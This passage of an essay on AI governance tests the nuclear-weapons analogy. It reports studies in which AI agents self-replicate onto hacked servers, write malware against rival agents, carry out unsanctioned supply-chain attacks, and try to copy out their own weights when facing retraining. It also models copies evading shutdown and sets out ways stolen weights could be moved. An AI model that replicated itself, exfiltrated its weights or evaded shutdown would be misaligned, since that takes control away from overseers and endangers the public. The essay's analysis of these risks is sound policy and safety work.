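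The advice depends on whether the AI race is modeled as Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, a driver who is sure the other will keep going should swerve, because a crash is worse than losing. Leaders who refuse to slow down because their rivals won't are acting as if they were in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which makes sense only if they think losing the race is worse than a crash. Chicken may still be too optimistic a model, since it assumes one swerve prevents the collision. If a single developer could lose control of a superintelligent system, its rival's caution would not protect anyone.

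### What they would do instead

Klyman and Piliero would still limit access to compute, but they expect that nobody could stop a finished model from spreading, so they prefer rules about behaviour. One precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet ships kept their distance and gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres. AI powers could similarly notify one another of serious incidents or large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty makes states answer for what their companies do in space, and a similar rule would give governments a reason to supervise AI developers. Klyman and Piliero would also require risk assessments before deployment, as is done for dangerous biological research.

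These precedents deserve the same scrutiny as the nuclear one. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, but within a few years American officials were accusing China of breaking it. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining. The naval agreement worked better, partly because a captain can see how close another ship is. Governments would need some comparable way to check notices of training runs.

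In their podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, the nuclear-policy analysts LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, and harder, as it was with nuclear weapons. The way the IAEA works supports starting at home, because its inspectors check records that each state requires its own nuclear operators to keep. A state that required nothing of its AI companies would have no such records to show. Requiring companies to report large training runs and security breaches would also do little to reduce a country's lead, so a government could start without waiting for its rivals.

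## The case that the comparison understates the danger: systems that copy themselves and pursue goals

While the nuclear-policy scholars think the comparison makes AI look too easy to govern, other critics, most of whom fear losing control of AI, think it makes AI look too safe. Uranium doesn't copy itself or pursue goals. A sealed drum of it stays where it is until a person moves it, so the guards only have to watch people. These critics expect that anyone guarding an advanced AI system would have to watch the system itself as well.

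Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising version of this case. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which drafted the treaty limiting training runs, and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The claim covers any group on the planet that uses "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?* Amodei's remark about North Korea assumed that a weapon's danger depends on who holds it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would hardly matter who owned a superintelligence, because it would not be working for its owner.

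Their reason is that training rewards behaviour, and developers cannot choose the aims that produce it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many children, yet their descendants use contraception. Similarly, an AI that behaved helpfully throughout training might have picked up some other aim that happened to produce helpful behaviour there. Soares doesn't assume such systems would be malicious, but he said that if they don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

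Yudkowsky and Soares compare superhuman AI to a nuclear reactor. A reactor runs steadily when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. If the average rises above one, the power grows by itself. Fission releases most neutrons at once, and a reactor that could run on those alone might multiply its power many times in a second. Operators can keep up only because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late, some of them after nearly a minute, and the average must not exceed one by more than that small margin. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators had disabled safety systems and withdrawn most of the control rods, and when they pressed the emergency button, the design of the rods made the power surge. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to amplify itself in a similar way, outpace its operators, leave little room for error and have quirks its builders have not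 understood.

This is a better comparison than the drum, but a reactor does nothing to keep its operators away from the control rods, and the chain reaction at Chernobyl stopped once the explosion had scattered the core. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, objects to the book's lesson from Chernobyl, that people play down catastrophic risks. History is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, and Yudkowsky himself once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

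Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, argues that the danger comes from combining ability with goals. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his co-authors warned that companies were building agents that plan and act on their own, which could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Plutonium has no goals, so this remedy has no nuclear equivalent.

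The most popular version of the argument is that AI can make more powerful AI, whereas nuclear weapons cannot invent more powerful nuclear weapons. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote this in The Economist in 2023. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology had used almost the same line that spring in a widely watched talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*. A fission bomb does trigger a hydrogen bomb, but physicists had to design both.

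### Copying, adapting and improving

These arguments mix three properties: copying itself, adapting to obstacles and improving its successors. A hazard can have one without the others.

| Hazard | Copies itself | Adapts to obstacles | Improves its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium or plutonium | No | No | No |
| Pathogen | Yes | Only by evolution | Not by design |
| Ordinary computer worm | Yes | Only if its author rewrites it | No |
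| AI agent in 2026 | In tests against weak targets | Partly, in tests | Partly, while people direct the work |

Pathogens also copy themselves, which is largely why biosafety rules exist, so copying alone does not make AI new. Pathogens adapt too, because mutations that help them evade a vaccine or drug will spread. But a pathogen cannot deliberately design a better version of itself. Its mutations are random and most are useless or harmful, so it needs many generations to get past an obstacle that an intelligent attacker might get past in an afternoon.

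A file of model weights can't copy itself or pursue goals until someone runs it as an agent. The argument that the uranium comparison understates the danger therefore applies to running agents, and it gets stronger as developers give them longer tasks and more access.

### A growth example

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between a passive and a self-copying hazard. Suppose that 100 copies of an AI agent are running on machines without authorisation. Each copy gains enough money or computing power to start an average of 0.10 new copies a day, and defenders shut down 5 per cent of the copies each day. After t days there are 100 × e^((0.10 − 0.05)t) copies, so the number doubles about every 14 days (0.693 ÷ 0.05). By comparison, 100 units of a radioactive material that decays by 5 per cent a day would shrink by half in about 14 days.

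| Invented case | Gained per day | Lost per day | At the start | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive release | 0 | 0.05 | 100 | 22 | 1 |
| Copies, slow shutdown | 0.10 | 0.05 | 100 | 448 | about 9,000 |
| Copies, shutdown equals gain | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copies, fast shutdown | 0.10 | 0.12 | 100 | 55 | 17 |

The same 5 per cent daily loss almost eliminates the material but leaves 90 times as many copies as at the start. Halving a passive release halves what is left on any later day, whereas halving the number of escaped copies only delays the same result by one doubling time, which is 14 days here. Growth would eventually slow as the copies ran out of machines they could reach, but the early weeks matter most to a defender.

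Defenders can stop a self-copying AI without catching every copy if they shut copies down faster than new ones start, as public health officials can end an epidemic without finding every case. If the shutdown rate stayed where the defenders set it, a self-copying AI would be a familiar kind of hazard.

Containing hazardous materials relies on rates that don't change in response to the people measuring them. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so engineers can calculate once how thick a wall must be and how long an area must stay closed. An agent that copies itself and pursues a goal may notice which copies get caught and change its behavior.

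In the last row of the table, defenders shut down copies at a rate of 0.12 a day and the copies are dying out. If the copies get slightly better at hiding, so that this rate falls by 0.001 each day, their number drops from 100 to about 82 by day 20, returns to 100 by day 40 and reaches about 950 by day 90. Even accurate measurements from the first two weeks would wrongly suggest that the defenders were winning. Defenders also learn and could push the rate back up, so, unlike with radioactive iodine, which does not adapt, the outcome depends on which side adapts faster.

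### What the tests have found

Researchers have measured copying more thoroughly than the other two properties. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built 20 evaluations called RepliBench. They cover the separate skills a model would need to spread by itself: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. Tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5 per cent of attempts, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded in more than 60 per cent.

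UK AISI nevertheless judged that current models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a model making a real attempt would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. The models did best at early steps such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running. AISI also warns that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still be unable to put them together.

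Five months later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a deliberately weak server and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Release | Working copies, excluding runs where the model refused |
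|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Setting up the copy was harder than breaking in. Opus 4.5 got into the target every time it tried, but only six of those runs ended with a working copy. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. Only the Qwen runs are therefore self-copying in the strict sense. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, but Air and colleagues found that its refusals depended on how they framed the task.

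The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one run, they gave a single instruction to the smaller Qwen model on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human intervention. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Multiplying those rates gives about one complete chain in a thousand attempts, although an agent operating outside a test could try again.

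*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Euronews, 2026) warns that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies already existed elsewhere. Air and colleagues point out that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to notice an intruder. Even if companies removed each copy as soon as they noticed it, that delay would mean a shutdown rate of roughly 0.07 a day in the growth example. Copies that each spread to one new computer every ten days would multiply faster than they were shut down.

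But nobody tested whether the agent could find servers to copy itself to. Air and colleagues gave it the name of each target, and none of the targets had the monitoring that a company would normally have. They think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, likened the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. His criticism is fair, so the 81 per cent is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a well-run network. The rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months is harder to dismiss, because the targets stayed the same.

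Developers have given replication less weight in their rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

### Scarce hardware

The main objection to these results is that a copy is useless without hardware to run it, and few computers have the chips a frontier model needs. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one expert said a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself. Even the larger Qwen model has 119 gigabytes of weights, and Air and colleagues ran it on two H100 chips.

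Two experiments in 2026 tried to get around this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from researchers in Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. It runs the model that plans the next infection on the graphics chips of the computers it infects, so the attacker need not supply hardware after the start. The virus is still limited to computers with good graphics chips.

*Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman bought 15 television boxes at about $55 each and split Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma model across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 word fragments a second, or about 34,000 a day, which an agent could easily use up on one modest job. The researchers split the model themselves, so the test showed only that very cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model.

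They then tested whether a model could do the spreading. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, had to move through a network of eight machines, setting up a small Llama model on each. *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the study from 华尔街见闻, reports that it reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Anthropic had made the machines trivial to break into and called the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 is also much too big for a television box and ran on a separate server throughout, so it spread a weaker model and never copied itself.

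Anthropic predicts that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one small enough for cheap devices could replicate on its own by the end of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Freedom Bunker accuses the company, which sells closed models, of building a case against open releases. This is a reason for caution about the forecast, though Palisade's separate results lend it some support.

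The hardware objection still holds in a narrower form. The common, badly defended machines can run only weak or very slow models, and the machines that can run strong ones are fewer and usually better guarded. The Chinese account mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly television boxes and routers, whose combined computing power would be about that of 40 H100s. That would be very little for a superintelligence to run on, but enough to make it a serious nuisance. MIRI's treaty inspectors would register any cluster equal to 16 H100s, but they would have no building to visit because the devices are scattered.

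*Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian article on the study, cites one real case to compare with the example: the cleanup of Mirai, a worm that took over cameras and routers in 2016. Where internet providers isolated infected customers, they removed 92 per cent of infections in 14 days, a rate of about 0.18 a day. To keep spreading at that rate of removal, a replicator would have to double in less than four days, before losses. Anthropic expects a doubling time of "days", so the rates of growth and removal would be close. Mirai was an easy case, however, because it was stored only in a device's memory and a restart deleted it.

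In the study, the success rate of a small Qwen model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent later, when each copy passed notes on what had worked and what had failed to the next. No pathogen can do this, because it passes on only its genes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a population gains 0.05 copies a day and loses 0.07. If its gain rate rose in the same proportion as that success rate, it would reach about 0.093, and the population would grow instead of dying out.

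### Whether the goals are more than shallow

An ability to replicate is dangerous only if something tries to use it, and Air and colleagues measured only the ability. AISI has seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming in tests, and found no model reasoning aloud about underperforming. Earlier experiments did produce attempts to replicate, but under contrived conditions. In one, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group.

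The evidence from 2026 is more worrying because the triggers are more ordinary. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which agents on one virtual machine each had to convert the same Python program into a different language, without knowing about the others. When they found something interfering with their work, they wrote self-replicating malware against one another within four hours, disabled accounts, stopped rival processes and tried to hide their code. *Anthropic's AI agents started a virtual war. The chat logs are unhinged*, which seems to be about the same test, names the models as Claude.

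UK AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will later install. Astra carried them out in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's article that month, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Nobody had asked for the attacks and the targets were out of bounds, but the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not see this rate. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue operations inside AI companies.

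None of this requires a lasting wish to survive or rule. The agents in the coding test seem to have had no goal beyond finishing the translation, and they attacked their rivals to achieve it. Sceptics are right that this goal is shallow. Yudkowsky and Soares need much deeper and more stable goals for their conclusion, and *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) is right to call the matter unsettled. A shallow goal is enough for the growth example, though, because an agent that evades shutdown to finish its work lowers the shutdown rate, whatever it would do afterwards.

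People can also supply the goal. In 2023 an anonymous developer told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it did little beyond posting grandiose tweets. A criminal with a replicating agent would give it a more practical goal, and the experts Live Science consulted worry more about such criminal use than about a model acting on its own initiative. But relying on goals supplied by people weakens the case that the nuclear comparison understates the danger, because an agent carrying out a criminal's instructions is closer to an ordinary weapon.

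### Designing better successors

Unlike bombs, AI systems do a growing share of the work of designing their successors, though they do not yet do it without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company also warned that recursive self-improvement might arrive sooner than people expect, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The share of code is a poor measure of how much AI contributes to design, since engineers could accept a lot of routine code from a model that had no useful ideas about what to build.

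*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, gave agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both papers the agents produced. R&D World reports that the team could not agree whether the agents had lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to abandon a bad idea. The study was small, the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and core members of the team had publicly called imminent recursive self-improvement unlikely. Even so, it suggests that AI research still depends on people to decide what to try next.

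Harari's contrast therefore describes something that has partly happened. It also matters for containment, because defenders who learn to catch one generation of a worm can usually catch its later copies, but what they learned might not work against better-designed successors.

### Ordinary faults

Some engineers attribute the same incidents to ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a network port open, giving an agent more permissions than it needed or misconfiguring a test environment, as happened in several of the 2026 cases in which models under test reached outside systems. ThaiCERT makes a similar point about the coding agents, and adds that models may attack competing systems when nobody restricts their permissions properly. On this view, developers need better security practice rather than a new theory of hazards.

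The mistakes are real, and fixing them would help whatever one thinks about goals. But even an ordinary mistake is more dangerous around a system that searches for ways to finish its task. A hole in the fence around a uranium store does no harm until a thief finds it, and it may go unnoticed for years. An agent tries one route after another, so if a hole offers a quicker way to finish, the agent will probably find it. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares chose a reactor, where small errors grow, for their comparison.

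Ordinary security measures also help. Britain has banned default passwords on connected devices, the weakness that the Mirai botnet exploited. Anthropic's researchers want more such measures but expect AI botnets to adapt to some of them. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they advise people to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

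## Whether AI has an equivalent of fissile material

An AI agent that copies itself needs chips to run on, and a company needs far more of them to train a stronger one. Chips are therefore the usual candidate for AI's fissile material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares chip factories to uranium mines and refineries in an appendix, and training to enrichment. Training produces a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor.

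Sastry and colleagues admit that the analogy is inexact. Chips process data during training, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. This leaves a gap in the comparison, because nuclear inspectors monitor both the plant and the enriched uranium that leaves it. On this comparison, the counterpart of the uranium is the file of model weights.

| Property | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
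|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | Kilograms: the IAEA's accounting unit is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Tens of thousands for a frontier training run, but about 16 to run one copy of a very large model |
| Who can make it | A dozen or so governments and the companies they license | One Taiwanese company makes the large majority, using machines from one Dutch company |
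| Detectability | Gives off radiation that instruments can match to particular isotopes | Gives off none; large data centres stand out by their size, heat and power use, but a single server does not |
| Whether use consumes it | Yes, at once in a bomb and slowly in a reactor | No, though a chip falls behind newer ones within a few years |
| Substitutes | Almost none | Larger numbers of weaker chips, rented chips, more efficient training |
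| What exists once the process is finished | Metal, enough for a limited number of bombs | A file that anyone who holds it can copy without limit |

Chips look easier to control than uranium at the supplier level. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the sensitive goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production have only one. But chips are harder to track in transit, because they don't emit the radiation that much of nuclear inspection relies on, and a crate of them looks like any other electronics.

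A smuggled chip can train many models, whereas a bomb test uses up its plutonium. But plutonium produced in the 1960s is still dangerous, while a chip from 2022 is already well behind the best. Leaked chips do their damage over a few years, so a government that tightens its controls can recover from past failures in a way that nuclear inspectors cannot.

Negotiators judge a country's enrichment capacity by its "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Chips allow a similar calculation. Ten thousand H100s, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, a threshold regulators have used to identify the largest training runs. Real clusters run well below full speed, so a year is more realistic. The AI calculation is less stable than the nuclear one, because developers keep learning to train equally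 capable models with less compute, while a bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did decades ago.

### The Nth Country Experiment

A secret American experiment provides some of the best evidence that material was a bigger barrier to the bomb than knowledge. In the early 1960s, analysts worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of further states would build nuclear weapons. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California tested whether a few capable physicists could design a bomb from public sources alone. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967, and the three young physicists the laboratory hired had little or no experience of nuclear physics.

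The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has released what the government will disclose. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started in spring 1964. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read only open literature, though the laboratory ran calculations for them on its computers. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression.

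The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three. The physicists' design underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They learned the result only after their last briefing at the laboratory, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as Hiroshima. *Briefing on Nth Country Study* (Fulton, 1967), a memo to State Department colleagues, described the outcome as a workable design by three young physicists working part-time with no access to classified information.

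The physicists never had to obtain the plutonium. According to an appendix to their report, producing it would have been the weapon's major expense. A reactor and processing plants would have cost about $60 million (roughly $600 million in today's money), plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation.

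The experiment is weaker evidence about the skills needed to build a bomb. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have managed the design, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also said that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer. Much weapons skill comes from practice, and the team did not have to machine any parts. Sastry and colleagues cite later research which found that design information was often not enough for a country to get the bomb. So the experiment shows that a country with good physicists could work out a bomb design despite secrecy, and the cost estimate explains why it would still have been a long way from a weapon.

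### What an AI version would show

An AI version of the experiment might give three good machine-learning graduates published papers and open code, keep them away from the staff of leading companies, and ask them to plan how to train a model close to the frontier. Developers of open models publish so much that the plan would probably be respectable, but it would be harder to judge than the bomb design. The Livermore physicists could argue on paper, without a test, that their fission weapon would work, but they admitted they could not do the same for a hydrogen bomb. A training plan is closer to the hydrogen bomb, because developers find out whether a method works at scale by trying it. Lack of practical experience might therefore be a serious barrier for a team with no chips to practise on.

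A more revealing test would be to give another team the finished weights and see how soon they could use the model. They would need no training plan or large cluster, and with a few suitable servers they might have it running in days. Complete blueprints would have saved the Livermore team three years of design work but brought them no closer to having plutonium.

Sastry and colleagues identify the release of model weights as the main weakness in their own nuclear comparison. They see no obvious nuclear parallel, since anyone with moderate skill in machine learning can then avoid the computation needed for training. Adapting a finished model through further training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to create it, according to research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A published model therefore resembles a free supply of uranium that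 somebody else has already enriched.

### Copying a model

Suppose a model has one trillion adjustable numbers, called weights, and its developer stores each one in a single byte. The weights take up one trillion bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. At eight bits per byte, an internet line that carries one gigabit, or one billion bits, each second would move the file in about two hours and 13 minutes. A ten-gigabit line would take about 13 minutes.

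A company could slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast each server that holds them can send out data. At one megabit a second, copying the weights from one server would take about 93 days, which might be long enough for someone to notice. The server could still answer customers, because text takes up so little capacity. But a thief who controlled 100 servers could copy a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in less than a day, and an insider with a portable drive would not need the network.

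Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that hackers or insiders could steal a closed model such as GPT-4 and run it where regulators would struggle to find it. Outsiders cannot tell how often such thefts happen. The company may not notice, because copying a model leaves the original in place, and if it does notice, it has little reason to publicise the theft. The indirect evidence is worrying. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, whose business is storing models, and even Hendrycks and his colleagues do not expect companies to keep weights from a superpower.

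Companies can still make models harder to steal, and doing so is worthwhile. But a thief who takes 1 per cent of a uranium store's stock does not get the other 99 per cent, whereas one successful theft of a model gives the thief all of it.

### Who makes the chips

Around 2020, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips that companies ordered from outside factories, and Samsung made the rest. TSMC relies on machines that print extremely fine circuit patterns with ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make even moderately advanced chips in 2023.

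China is trying to build an independent supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI processors, but that China remains five to ten years behind in data-centre chips. The processor count overstates China's capacity because each Chinese chip does less work. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading designer. It cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, puts Huawei's output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, and says the share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

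Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, call the concentration in chip making temporary, and over a long enough period they are probably right. Ansari notes that assessments of Chinese progress vary widely, from "generations behind" in some kinds of equipment to near parity with recent Western chip designs. But a country that can make one good chip can't necessarily make millions, and estimates for 2026 put China far behind in quantity. For now, chip making has a chokepoint with fewer suppliers than the nuclear one.

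Horowitz and Kahn have a better argument about demand. If models that anyone can download are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, governments have less reason to stockpile the best chips. Restricting the supply of chips would still be possible, but it would control little that matters. The argument depends on how close those models stay to the frontier and whether the most dangerous uses need the best models.

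### Smuggled and licensed chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The likely range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the number in two ways. It added up the chips that, according to indictments and press investigations, went missing or left legal channels, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then scaled up the total, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of such cases, and got a median of about 530,000. It also estimated how many dealers in China sell banned chips and how many each dealer sells, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence and several of the assumptions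 about dealers come from an earlier think-tank study. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Epoch says it cannot confidently choose between detection rates of 10 per cent and 80 per cent, which would give very different totals.

Individual cases suggest how such large numbers are possible. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed much of it on to China, although they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth arrived. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is about a thousand chips. Epoch AI also found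 a gap in trade records that may reflect smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Enforcement has become more active. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. It has also opened a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, but had announced no charges against it. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reports that prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for information as a witness in the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases, and that Nvidia says it is cooperating.

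Controls on uranium and AI chips are held to different standards. The world holds more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. If 3 per cent of it went missing, that would be enough for more than a thousand bombs, and nobody would call the nuclear regime a success. Losing 3 per cent of the world's AI chips still leaves the United States far ahead. The loss matters more if the aim is to stop a rival from training any large model, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s needs only about 1.5 per cent of the smuggled total.

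American policy has also changed how much China can buy legally. Washington restricted advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply, but it reversed that decision in July. China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 a new US rule let officials approve sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so China could legally gain more compute under this rule than Epoch's central estimate of all the compute smuggled in through 2025.

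Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI says US rules generally allow. This helps explain why estimates of Chinese compute differ so much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese ownership at just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, includes smuggled and rented chips and puts the share at about an eighth.

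AI developers can rent chips from cloud companies, much as countries without enrichment plants pay others to enrich uranium for them. But the uranium supplier decides how far to enrich it and sends back fuel unsuitable for a bomb, while a cloud company usually doesn't know how capable a model its customer will produce.

### Watching the chips, and training in several places

Governments could make up for some of these leaks if chips reported where they were and what they were doing. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 proposed hardware controls and rated how close each is to use. Governments and companies can already apply export controls, inspect sites, monitor power consumption and check cloud companies' billing records. The location checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could come soon and, by one estimate, would cost less than $1 million over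 several years.

The controls that a treaty would most need are less mature. They include meters on the chip that count its operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip without a valid licence. An H100 already counts many of its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, so an owner can access them through the chip's software. Researchers whom Ansari cites expect meters to take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. By then, chip making may be less concentrated, which would make it harder for governments to require meters. Ansari's ratings are based on published proposals rather than tests, so they are more useful for identifying which ideas lack a prototype than for predicting when one will arrive.

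Ansari does not think the devices have to be unbreakable. A state with a specialist laboratory could defeat the protection on one chip, but doing so for thousands would be impractical. It may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it does with the seals that IAEA inspectors put on nuclear equipment. A backdoor that a state inserted at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

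All of this is easier if training happens in a few large buildings, but training may become more spread out. Developers normally keep the chips for a training run close together because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

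This is harder with a frontier model because there is more data to copy. Ten billion numbers at one byte each take 80 seconds to send over a one-gigabit line. A trillion take over two hours, so sites that exchanged a full set every 38 minutes could not keep up. Compression would help, and companies with several data centres can afford lines a hundred times faster. Ordinary internet connections are therefore still an obstacle for frontier models, but a rich company or a state could probably link a few large sites.

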